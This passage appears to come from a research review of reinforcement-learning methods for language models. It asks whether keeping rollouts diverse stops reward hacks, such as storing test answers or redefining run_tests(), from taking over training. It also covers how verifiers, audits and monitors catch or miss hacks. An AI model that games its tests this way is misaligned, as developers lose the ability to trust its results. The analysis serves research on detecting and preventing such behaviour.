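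For two rollouts with gradients of equal length, MEI is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and 2 if they are identical. For a group of 16, the maximum is 16. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal value measured on two Qwen models before RL.

In the GRPO run they describe in most detail, MEI crossed this threshold early in training, well before it surged and accuracy collapsed. Developers therefore have time to act after the crossing, but they can't tell from it how much. The first crossing is a reason to inspect the rollouts, while the surge is probably the better reason to stop a run. Developers who use other models should measure the normal range themselves.

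### Balancing the named strategies

Before training, Mesh Learning has another language model suggest four methods for each problem, leaving out calculations and answers. Each method becomes a prefix for its own group of rollouts. The trained model learns to consider whether the suggested method suits the problem, and at test time it proposes a method itself.

A balancing term then compares how much each strategy has grown, measured as the average log-probability of its correct rollouts under the current model minus their average under the starting model. A softmax turns these differences into shares, and the penalty increases as the shares become less equal. If the loop has gained 2 nats and the formula 1 nat, the shares are 73% and 27%, so the term pushes the loop's probability down and the formula's up. If both have gained the same amount, it has no effect. Because the term equalises growth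 rather than probability, it doesn't by itself make a rare strategy common.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's average percentage accuracy over four attempts per problem. The middle column shows the best score among GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty.

| Benchmark | Before RL | Best standard method | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 13.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
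| AIME 2025 | 21.6 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| MATH-500 | 62.5 | 84.3 | 86.8 |
| GPQA, science questions | 13.7 | 45.8 | 47.9 |

The 13.4-point gain on AIME 2026 amounts to 16 more correct answers in 120 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained 1.6 to 3.4 points. At 128 attempts, Qwen3-4B's lead over the baselines on the two AIME tests grew to about 30 points, which is hard to explain by luck on a few problems.

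The prefixes alone brought little or no improvement. For example, GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME 2026 with or without them. Naming strategies therefore isn't enough if one of them can still dominate during training. Huang and colleagues didn't report results for the balancing term without prefixes, so its separate contribution is unknown.

### Choosing between them

| Method | Main extra cost | Who names the strategies | How collapse can still occur |
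|---|---|---|---|
| EliteReplay | A search before training and a replay batch at each step | A language model, after reading correct solutions | The archive lacks a strategy, or replay stops |
| Adaptive replay | 128 samples per problem before training | Nobody, because embeddings separate solutions | The saved solutions differ only in wording |
| RePPO | Rollouts and a critic for every policy | The developer, by choosing behaviour features | Policies share a strategy and differ in style |
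| MoDA | A reward model in training and one response per role in use | Nobody, because the model develops its own roles | Roles differ on the surface, or the user omits them |
| Mesh Learning | Method suggestions for every problem before training | A language model, before training | The suggestions miss a strategy, or one has no correct rollouts to balance |

Building the archives takes a lot of sampling. EliteReplay's search took 72,000 generations, about 70% as many as the RL run that followed. Adaptive replay took 960,000, more than five times as many as its RL run on the larger model. Developers can spread this sampling over several runs by reusing an archive, as long as the runs start from the same model.

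For tasks with a verifier, replaying a small archive at a low weight is a sensible first choice. Ordinary samples provide most of the benefit, and a search is worth adding when the model rarely produces some important strategies. Mesh Learning is promising when another model can list the plausible methods for each problem. MoDA suits open-ended requests where the user wants several answers at once. RePPO is worth using only if the developer can measure features that reflect how a problem is solved.

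A fixed archive protects only strategies the starting model could already use, so a strategy that the model discovers during RL can still disappear unless the developer adds it to the archive. The archive also inherits the verifier's mistakes, and replay would keep teaching any exploit it contains. But the developer can read 1,500 saved solutions before training and delete the exploits, which is much easier than finding them among the rollouts of a long run.

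## Whether diversity can stop an exploit from taking over

A developer can delete exploits from an archive before training, but not from the millions of rollouts generated during training. If the model finds an exploit partway through a run, the objective has to keep that exploit from taking over.

In Geodesic's toy model, a faithful strategy, which makes an honest attempt at the task, earns an average reward of 0.8, an exploit always earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The exploit earns more because it also works on tasks the model can't yet solve. It can therefore overtake the faithful strategy even if it starts out less common. In the earlier comparison of a loop with stored test answers, the two earned the same reward, so the one that was already more common increased its share.

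### Ordinary training delays a rare exploit

Suppose the model uses the faithful strategy 30% of the time and the exploit 1% of the time, and the average reward is 0.25. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the faithful strategy's logit by 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 and the exploit's by 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075. The faithful strategy goes from 30 times as common as the exploit to 35 times, even though it earns less, because the model samples it much more often.

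This lead doesn't last, because once the policy almost always uses the faithful strategy, the average reward is about 0.8 and only the exploit does better than average. Geodesic found that a policy with a low starting share of exploits learns the faithful strategy first, then turns sharply towards the exploit if training continues. In this model, with very small steps, the highest-reward strategy always takes over eventually.

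The delay can be long. When only the two strategies remain and the exploit has probability e, the logarithm of its odds grows at a rate of 0.4 × e × (1 − e). The exploit then takes about 270 steps to grow from 1% to half of all rollouts, and roughly ten times as long, about 2,500 steps, if it starts at 0.1%.

The delay comes from the same softmax effect that makes rare honest strategies lose probability. An update rule that protects rare strategies from this effect also protects rare exploits. Replicator dynamics, which avoid the effect, would take the exploit from 1% to 50% in only 23 steps.

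Small groups make the delay less reliable. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups and large steps, some runs sampled the exploit early and learned it, even though the average update from the same starting points would have led to the faithful strategy over the same number of steps.

### Pass@4 can slow the exploit or speed it up

Under pass@4, the result depends on why the faithful strategy earns only 0.8. If every attempt has an 80% chance of success, at least one of four faithful attempts succeeds 99.84% of the time, so the exploit's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.0016. The pass@k weight at an 80% success rate is only 0.032, and the exploit needs about 10,800 steps to grow from 1% to half.

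The faithful strategy might instead always solve 80% of the prompts and never solve the rest, which is closer to Geodesic's description of a model that can solve only 80% of its tasks faithfully. Extra attempts don't help on the unsolved prompts, so the exploit's lead stays at 0.2. The unsolved prompts also get the most weight, nearly 4 while the exploit is rare, and the solved prompts get none. The exploit reaches half in about 86 steps, three times as fast as in ordinary training.

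These figures assume the model uses the same mixture of strategies on every prompt. A model that can recognise the prompts it can't solve might cheat only on those, where cheating wouldn't replace any correct answers. The harm is greater if cheating on hard prompts makes the model more likely to cheat on easy ones.

Real training sets contain both kinds of failure. Before raising k, a developer can sample each prompt many times to check whether failures are spread across prompts or concentrated on a few. If they are concentrated, pass@k training rewards an exploit most strongly on the prompts the model has no legitimate way to solve.

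### A bonus for rare strategies promotes a rare exploit

A bonus that fully equalises strategies limits a single exploit to half of the accepted responses, but it also helps the exploit reach that share. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains twelve accepted faithful rollouts, one accepted exploit and three failures. GRPO gives all thirteen accepted rollouts an advantage of +0.48. With the default bonus from *G2RPO*, the exploit gets +8.7 and each accepted faithful rollout gets −0.2. The bonus therefore removes the delay that a rare exploit would otherwise face.

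The limit of one half also depends on how many kinds of exploit and faithful strategy there are. If three exploits (storing the test answers, editing the tests and making the test program exit early) and one faithful strategy have equal shares, the hacked share is 75%. With three faithful strategies and one exploit, it is 25%. A clustering method that separates exploits by their wording can raise the hacked share even if the model has found no new way to cheat.

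### Penalties on failures and on drift

Negative-sample reinforcement penalises a fifth of the faithful attempts but never the exploit. These penalties can make the exploit more likely even in a step where no rollout used it. With large groups, the exploit takes about 270 steps to make up half of the rollouts, as in ordinary training.

A KL penalty limits how far the exploit's odds can rise. At a strength of 0.02, the reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. An exploit that starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 relative to the faithful strategy ends at about 2.2 to 1.

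A penalty of 0.05 would hold the same exploit to odds of about 1 to 180, and the model could still learn to replace failures with faithful solutions. But on a prompt that the faithful strategy never solves, the reward gap is 1, and the exploit can reach odds of about 48,500 to 1 under the same penalty. A penalty strong enough for those prompts would hold back an honest solution that is as rare as the exploit just as much, because both earn the same reward.

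The calculation for a gap of 0.2 assumes that the faithful strategy's failures are random. If the model can instead learn which faithful attempts fail and avoid them, the faithful strategy's reward rises to 1 and the exploit loses its advantage. Under the KL target, the exploit's odds would then be about 1.25 to 10,000. Training that makes the faithful strategy more reliable may therefore suppress an exploit more than training that preserves several faithful strategies.

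### Replaying solutions that someone has checked

Replay can oppose the exploit directly if the archive contains only faithful solutions. In the toy model, a replay weight of 0.05, the value EliteReplay uses, stops the exploit's share of rollouts from growing past about 74%. Any weight above one sixth keeps it from growing at all. These numbers won't carry over exactly to a language model, where the replay loss averages over tokens and the RL advantages have a different scale. Unlike the other objectives, replay can use a person's judgement about which accepted solutions are faithful.

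Training several policies doesn't provide that judgement. Some policies may never find the exploit, as in Geodesic's repeated runs, but a developer who picks the policy with the highest verifier score will probably pick one that cheats.

| Objective | What happens to the exploit in the toy model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Grows from 1% to half in about 270 steps, then continues |
| Pass@4, every attempt succeeds 80% of the time | Grows from 1% to half in about 10,800 steps |
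| Pass@4, a fifth of prompts never solved | Grows from 1% to half in about 86 steps |
| Bonus that equalises strategies | Reaches half of accepted responses; three variants reach three quarters |
| Negative-sample reinforcement | Grows from 1% to half in about 270 steps on average |
| KL penalty of 0.02 | Starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 and ends at 2.2 to 1 |
| Replay of checked solutions, weight 0.05 | Levels off at about 74% |

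### How the verifier's errors decide the winner

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask how inaccurate a verifier can be before training makes a model worse. Their answer depends on a single number:

J = share of correct responses accepted − share of wrong responses accepted

Training drives the share of wrong responses towards zero if J is positive and makes them take over if J is negative. If J is zero, training pushes in neither direction. Beyond determining the sign of J, verifier errors affect only the speed of training, so a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors added to the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

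The analysis behind this result assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept every kind of wrong response. An exploit violates this assumption because it is a kind of wrong response that the verifier always accepts. The result therefore may not hold when an exploit exists, even if the verifier accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones overall, as most verifiers do.

In the toy model, exploits start as 1% of all rollouts, or about 1.4% of the wrong ones. If the faithful strategy counts as correct, J = 0.8 − 0.014, or about 0.79. As training removes other wrong responses, exploits make up a growing share of those left, and J turns negative once that share exceeds 80%. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training. J then gives only the current direction, so developers should measure it repeatedly on fresh rollouts.

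The drift towards the most common correct strategy happens only while J is positive. If J is negative, the most common exploit displaces the other exploits, and the correct strategies become more evenly balanced as they disappear. A diversity score computed only on faithful responses could therefore improve while an exploit takes over.

In this model, a strategy can't return once its probability reaches zero, and one too rare to appear in any group has almost no chance of returning either. Diversity objectives can keep a faithful strategy from becoming that rare, even though they don't correct the verifier's errors.

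### When the hacked share grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) track exploits and correct responses separately in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so the acceptance rate the developer sees is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an exploit. Correctness, the probability of a correct response, is then the acceptance rate times one minus the hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits.

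The model can become more correct even as the hacked share of accepted answers rises. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 40%, correctness rises from 35% to 36%. If the hacked share rises to 45% instead, correctness falls to 33%, even though the verifier's reward curve looks the same in both cases.

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when the hacked share grows. Let g, h and n be the average gradients of log-probability for correct responses, exploits and rejected responses, and let q be the hacked share. With very small steps, the hacked share grows when:

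(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The first term, called leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct ones. The second term, called hack bias, comes from the exploits' own rewards. It is never negative, and it increases with the hacked share if the gradients stay the same.

In a softmax model with one strategy of each kind, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only when it is above one half. This matches the earlier result that the more common of two equally rewarded solutions becomes even more common. The threshold can be much lower in a neural network because its strategies share parameters. If leakage were −0.2 with the same hack bias, the hacked share would grow whenever it was above 10%.

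An objective that keeps the hacked share low also keeps hack bias low. But if leakage is positive, the hacked share grows no matter how low it starts. Leakage could be positive if the model learns to pay closer attention to the tests, which helps it write correct code but helps it even more to hard-code the answers.

In simulations with a simpler policy, correctness depended on the initial hacked share. When that share was 10%, both reward and correctness improved over the run. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

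### Why verifier feedback can't guarantee a cure

Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of response, A and B. A could be correct and B an exploit, or the reverse. The training record, including the prompts, responses, rewards, probabilities and gradients, is the same in both cases, so a method that relies only on this record makes the same update. If that update reduces exploits without reducing correct responses in the first case, it reduces correct responses without reducing exploits in the second.

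Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method with only the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct responses. More rollouts don't help, because they come with the same kind of feedback. The same limit applies to regularisation methods such as KL penalties, and to pass@k weights, rarity bonuses and negative-only updates, because they use only the policy and the verifier. These methods can distinguish A from B, but they can't determine from their inputs which one to keep.

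This is a worst-case result, because the guarantee would have to hold for every definition of correctness that fits the verifier's decisions. Developers usually know more about what is correct than they could learn from those decisions alone. Anyone who reads a function that stores the test answers knows that it isn't the intended solution, which rules out any definition that would count it as correct. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowing more about the task can remove the ambiguity their proofs depend on.

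The proof therefore rules out a guarantee but not success in practice. A diversity method might reduce exploits if they happen to be common and honest solutions rare. A judge that labels strategies might also help, because it can bring outside knowledge about what the task requires. Any separation of exploits from honest solutions would then come from that knowledge, which a diversity bonus might not use.

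### Using audits to remove exploits

An audit is a check that reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. One way to use audits is to penalise every exploit they find, but the penalty can also hurt correct responses that share parameters with the exploit. Moya and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty in three steps:

1. Use the audited exploits to estimate the gradient that would make exploits more likely.
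2. Remove the part of this gradient that lies along the verifier's reward gradient.
3. Add an update in the opposite direction of what remains.

The second step keeps the correction from changing how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Since accepted responses are either correct or exploits, any probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct responses. In a simulation with a neural policy, the adjusted penalty reduced exploits and increased correct responses, while the unadjusted penalty initially reduced both.

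The correction must be stronger than the verifier's push towards exploits. If that push continues, the theory gives a ceiling for the hacked share, and doubling the correction's strength halves the long-run ceiling. The guarantee also requires the audits to cover every exploit the policy uses and to keep giving a strong enough signal as training changes the policy. Partial coverage can work if the audited exploits resemble the unaudited ones.

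Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but an incorrect beginning, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. Before RL, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% exploits and 40% responses that the verifier would reject.

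After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the audit correction, 97.2% were correct when auditors checked every accepted response, and 95.2% when they checked a random quarter of them. The model had seen equal numbers of correct responses and exploits before RL, so the exploit probably took over because copying a hint is easier than following the rules.

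This is strong evidence that audits can work when the exploit is common and the checks are accurate. A rare exploit in a large run is a harder case. If a run produced 100 million rollouts and the verifier accepted half, auditing a quarter of the accepted rollouts would take 12.5 million checks. Auditing 1% of them would take only 500,000, but each exploit found would have to count 100 times to represent the ones missed, which would make the correction noisy.

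Measuring diversity can reduce the number of responses a developer needs to audit to find an exploit. If an exploit makes up 1% of accepted responses, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing it. If the developer first groups responses by strategy and checks a few from each group, a much smaller sample may be enough, provided the grouping separates the exploit from legitimate solutions.

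### Accepted answers to hard prompts are less trustworthy

Audits should also focus on prompts that the model rarely solves. Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong responses and all correct ones. If the model is correct half the time, about 5% of accepted responses are wrong. If it is correct 10% of the time, 31% are wrong, and if it is correct 1% of the time, 83% are wrong. The share rises because there are fewer correct responses to accept, even though the verifier is as accurate as before.

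In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in mathematics. They grouped prompts by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier accepted one, then had human experts and two language models recheck a sample of accepted responses. The table shows the share that each judged wrong.

| Attempts needed | Human experts | DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
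| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

Many such errors may be lucky guesses, where broken reasoning reaches the right final answer. Training rewards these guesses the same way it rewards exploits, though the model may not be able to repeat them. The language models found at most about half as many errors as the human experts, so a developer who uses a model as an auditor should first compare its judgements with people's.

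More sampling also didn't produce a better model. Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of accepted and rejected responses. Sampling 16 attempts per prompt instead of two tripled the usable pairs, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. False acceptances may be only part of the reason, because learning from rare responses also requires larger changes to the policy.

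These results come from preference training, but the same arithmetic applies to pass@k rewards. Pass@k training gives the most weight to prompts with low success rates, where accepted responses are most often wrong. An archive built through repeated sampling has the same problem, and the responses that needed many attempts are a good place to start checking the archive.

### The value of a spare strategy after a repair

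The best argument for diversity is that it speeds recovery. Once the developer repairs the verifier so that the exploit earns 0, the faithful strategy earns the higher reward, and it returns faster the more common it still is. The table shows how long this return would take in the toy model with ordinary training.

| Faithful share at the repair | Chance of appearing in a group of 16 | Steps to reach half |
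|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 3 |
| 1% | 15% | 68 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 6,300 |

A bonus that let three exploits reach three quarters of accepted responses would still have left the faithful strategy common enough to recover almost immediately. An objective that fails to prevent cheating can therefore still be useful if the developer expects to find and close the loophole.

How much the diversity bonus helps depends on when the repair comes. In ordinary training, the faithful strategy takes about 270 steps to fall to 1% after the exploit reaches half, so the bonus adds little if the repair comes early. Going back to an earlier checkpoint also restores the faithful strategy, but loses whatever the model has learned since. Replaying a few checked solutions may avoid that loss.

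The repair must also block the other exploits that the bonus preserved. If it blocks the stored answers but not edits to the tests, the policy still has a common exploit that earns a reward of 1, compared with 0.8 for the faithful strategy. The developer should therefore test the repaired verifier on examples of every exploit found in the run before returning to ordinary training.

### Varied rollouts and varied tasks

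Diversity can also mean training on many kinds of task, which may affect cheating differently from rewarding varied responses to each prompt. A trick that works on one set of unit tests is useless in most other tasks, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in nearly all of them.

*Physics of RL* explores this possibility with a toy model. Each rollout either uses reward-seeking, which is reasoning about how to earn reward, or relies on task-specific skills. On a single task, reward-seeking can dominate if it earns more reward from the start or if the model gets better at it quickly. When the model trains on many tasks, reward-seeking can also benefit from transfer, because getting better at it on one task makes the model better at it on others. With more tasks, reward-seeking can dominate from a lower starting probability.

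This result depends on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking has to give an advantage on average and transfer at least as well as task-specific skills. The model also assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help a reward-seeking rollout. *Physics of RL* presents the effect as a hypothesis to test and warns against taking the model's details too seriously. Varied tasks should also favour other general skills, such as arithmetic and careful reasoning.

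Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring what makes traits more common during RL. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, including reward-seeking.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether RL makes models seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one RL run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the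 effect. Neither study shows the effect of changing only the variety of tasks.

A diversity bonus wouldn't necessarily prevent reward-seeking. A model could write a loop on one attempt and a formula on the next because it expects the grader to reward variety. In another of Geodesic's toy models, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The reward curve is the same whichever one the model learns, and a bonus based on behaviour in training couldn't distinguish them either.

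Developers still need varied tasks to train a broadly capable model. The toy model suggests that they should fix exploitable verifiers before adding more tasks, so that reasoning about the grader gives as little advantage as possible. They should also track exploits separately for each kind of task, because a low average exploit rate can hide a few tasks where the language model has learned to cheat.

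## Testing whether an exploit takes over a run

Only experiments can show whether the toy model's predictions about exploits hold for real language models, because real models share parameters between strategies and can find new exploits during a run.

### What a sound test needs

The test environment should contain an exploit that the developer already knows how to detect. It should also have a second grader, hidden from training, that checks whether each response does the intended task. The verifier's reward can't replace this check, because it rises whether the model gets better at the task or uses the exploit.

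The developer should track the share of rollouts that use the exploit throughout the run, and train long enough to tell whether the objective prevents a takeover or only delays it. In the toy model, ordinary training takes about 270 steps to bring an exploit from 1% to half of all rollouts, so a 200-step test would make ordinary training look safe.

A run can also show less hacking only because it is learning more slowly. For example, at step 100 one objective might have a true success rate of 30% and a hacked share of 20%, while another has 15% and 5%. The second objective's hacked share may also reach 20% by the time its true success rate reaches 30%. A fair comparison therefore uses the hacked shares when each run first reaches the same true success rate. If the exploit takes over before a run reaches that rate, the developer should count the run as a takeover.

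Each objective also needs several repeat runs that differ only in their random seed. Takeovers tend to be all-or-nothing, so the number of runs matters more than the number of responses. If two objectives get three runs each and three of the six runs are taken over, all three will belong to the same objective 10% of the time by chance. With five runs each and five takeovers, the chance is 0.8%.

### A benchmark with a loophole in its tests

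An open benchmark published in December 2025 meets most of these requirements. It trains Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, using 16 rollouts per problem and 200 steps. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but not that a solution can replace this function by defining its own. A hidden grader runs the original tests, and a response counts as a hack if it passes its own version but fails the original.

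Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one attempt every four steps. Hacking still overtook honest solutions in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in 79% of their responses to test problems, so the hacked share, which counts only accepted responses, was at least 79%. In another 14% of responses, they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked, so confusion about the instructions is an unlikely explanation.

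The benchmark compares ways of using a monitor that flags suspected hacks. The developer can subtract a penalty from a flagged rollout's reward or screen the rollout, leaving it out of the update. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both sets of models also solved more problems than those trained without the loophole, so a model can learn the task here without cheating. Screening did slightly worse because it left in responses that solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Training kept rewarding those responses, and replacing the tests became more common.

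Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. Most runs either showed almost no hacking or ended with hacking rates of 40% to 60%. Across five monitors and three seeds, hacking passed 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time, so these counts are weak evidence that penalties are safer.

One of the failures shows how to set a penalty. Code earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty for a hack caught by the monitor was also 3. A detected hack therefore earned 0.5, and an undetected one earned 3.5. The monitor caught 90% of hacks, so the average hack earned 0.8. Most failed attempts earned only 0.5, so training still favoured hacking. A penalty above 3.33 would have removed this advantage.

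The type of mistake a monitor makes also matters. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right about only 80% of rollouts during training. Penalties based on it still kept hacking at 0% in all three runs, while hacking emerged in one of three runs with a monitor that was 90% accurate but made random errors. A language model judge caught 85% to 95% of hacks but also flagged so many honest solutions that its accuracy was about 50%, and the models it monitored learned less.

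The benchmark also included inoculation prompting, which trains the model with a prompt stating that cheating is acceptable, then removes the prompt. This gave some protection on average, but in a few runs the model learned to hack almost completely. None of the interventions was a diversity objective.

### Exploration that doesn't reach the honest strategy

Entropy bonuses and prompts that encourage exploration are among the simplest ways to keep a policy varied. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested both on language models that move through small grids drawn in text characters. Each grid has an observed reward, which is used in training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. In the Boat Race grid, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also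 earn it by stepping on and off a single tile.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On Boat Race, the two largest models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. A much larger model that completed laps without training on the task earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The exploit and completing laps therefore earn almost the same observed reward, as do the stored answers and the loop. The models learned the exploit because they found it immediately, while full laps never appeared in their rollouts.

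An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 didn't change this outcome. With a weight of 0.1, the models wrote incoherent text and the reward fell far below zero. An intermediate weight might have worked better, but the bonus acts on one token at a time, and completing a lap takes a long series of consistent moves.

The exploration prompt asked the model to consider unexplored regions and to question whether the obvious move was best. Çağatan and Zhao tried it on another grid, Absent Supervisor, where taking a shortcut is punished only when a supervisor is present. The model explored more at first, then settled on the shortcut. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help, and neither did a version of GRPO that assigns credit to each step separately.

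A larger model did better at the task, but the gap between observed and hidden reward stayed at about 15. With 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. With 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25.

These results are good evidence that a token-level entropy bonus is a poor defence, but weaker evidence about other diversity objectives. Each group had only four rollouts, so a strategy that the model used 1% of the time would appear in about 4% of groups. Pass@k rewards and diversity bonuses couldn't have reinforced laps that no rollout contained, but replaying a few example laps could have reinforced them.

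### Training methods that seem to hack less

Evolution strategies explore by changing the model's parameters instead of sampling different tokens. In each iteration, the method makes a set of copies of the model, adds small random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the original model towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

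change in parameters = learning rate × average of (normalised score × noise)

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared evolution strategies, using 30 copies of the model, with GRPO. One task was to train Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a few meaningless symbols could earn a high score.

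GRPO sometimes learned to write such symbols when it had no KL penalty or a penalty of 0.01. Evolution strategies, which had no KL penalty, didn't do this in four runs at each of two settings. Slow learning doesn't explain the difference, because evolution strategies reached average rewards of 0.89 and 0.92, while both GRPO settings that produced the exploit reached 0.87. However, GRPO also avoided the exploit, with a reward of 0.91, when the KL penalty was raised slightly to 0.0167.

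Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour solutions that still work after small changes to the model's parameters, and that exploits usually don't. This is plausible for exploits that require particular nonsense symbols, but less plausible for replacing a test function, which noisy copies of a model could probably still do. The method also averages its copies into one model instead of keeping them as separate strategies, so its success wouldn't show that diversity protects against exploits.

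The choice among ordinary RL algorithms can also change how often a model hacks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, with a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A much larger model judged whether their responses were hacks. Across models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for the largest.

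RLOO compares each rollout with the mean of the others and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight uses the refusal phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. At the same learning rate, RLOO therefore moves towards the phrase faster, and its reward did rise fastest in these runs. Yao and colleagues also attribute GRPO's lower rate to its normalisation, which weakens extreme rewards. In the toy model, dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of training but not the path, so comparing the algorithms at equal reward might remove much of the gap.

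DAPO lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster than GRPO does, to encourage exploration. It did much worse than GRPO on the smallest model and slightly better on the largest, so there is no consistent sign that this kind of exploration protects a model. The test also couldn't show whether an algorithm preserves honest strategies, because only the refusal phrase earned a positive reward.

Improving the reward made about as much difference as changing the algorithm. In a separate test on the smallest model, a reward based mainly on the form of the response led to a hacking rate of 42.6%. Adding a comparison with reference answers lowered it to 25.5%. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7%, because the model could mention objects without properly using the image.

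### A diversity term among other defences

The closest test of a diversity bonus against an exploitable reward comes from image generation. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text or to place the right objects in a scene. Ordinary GRPO raised scores on these tasks but produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. They measured the damage with several graders that training didn't optimise for, including HPSv3, a model of human preferences.

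GARDO combines several defences. It applies a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks most suspicious compared with the scores of two other reward models. It also updates the reference model during training. Its diversity term multiplies each positive advantage by the image's embedding distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so an unusual bad image gets no bonus.

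The table shows the trained score first and the HPSv3 score second.

| Training | Legible text | Correct objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 / 9.70 | 0.63 / 9.70 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 / 8.11 | 0.95 / 6.73 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.01, no division by standard deviation | 0.86 / 9.89 | 0.81 / 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 / 9.22 | 0.95 / 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 / 9.75 | 0.95 / 9.27 |

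The last two rows isolate what the diversity term adds to the other defences. It raised HPSv3 by 0.53 on the text task and 0.66 on the object task, with almost no change in the trained score. These gains are about a third of GARDO's total improvement over GRPO on the text task and a quarter on the object task. Most of the improvement came from the other defences, and this comparison doesn't show what the diversity term would achieve without them. He and colleagues tested the term alone in a small simulation, where it found several high-reward regions, but that simulation had no exploit.

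The term may also help by shrinking positive advantages, regardless of any effect on diversity. The average distance between images was only about 0.2, so multiplying by the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks most positive advantages to a fifth or less of their size. Negative advantages keep their full size, so training puts relatively more weight on penalising bad images. A control run that multiplied every positive advantage by the same small number would separate this effect from that of rewarding diversity.

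This is still the best evidence that a diversity term can reduce the damage from an exploitable reward. It probably applies best to an exploit that has already made the outputs look alike, because a common exploit gets a smaller multiplier. A rare exploit would look unusual and so get a larger multiplier.

### What decides whether an exploit spreads

Some exploits fade under ordinary training, which matters when judging whether an objective has stopped one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) created exploits of known frequency by making a verifier accept any response that contained a chosen word or phrase. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers and measured true accuracy with a correct verifier.

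The effect on accuracy depended on the trigger word. When the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models opened with that word but mostly kept reasoning correctly, and accuracy levelled off below its normal maximum. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

To explain the difference, they calculated each response's advantage under the correct verifier and averaged it over the responses that contained the trigger. The result is positive if those responses are right more often than average. For example, if the model solves 20% of problems overall but only 5% when it writes code, the result for "python" is negative. They then repeated the experiment on OLMo with many three-token phrases that the model already used in 5% to 15% of its responses:

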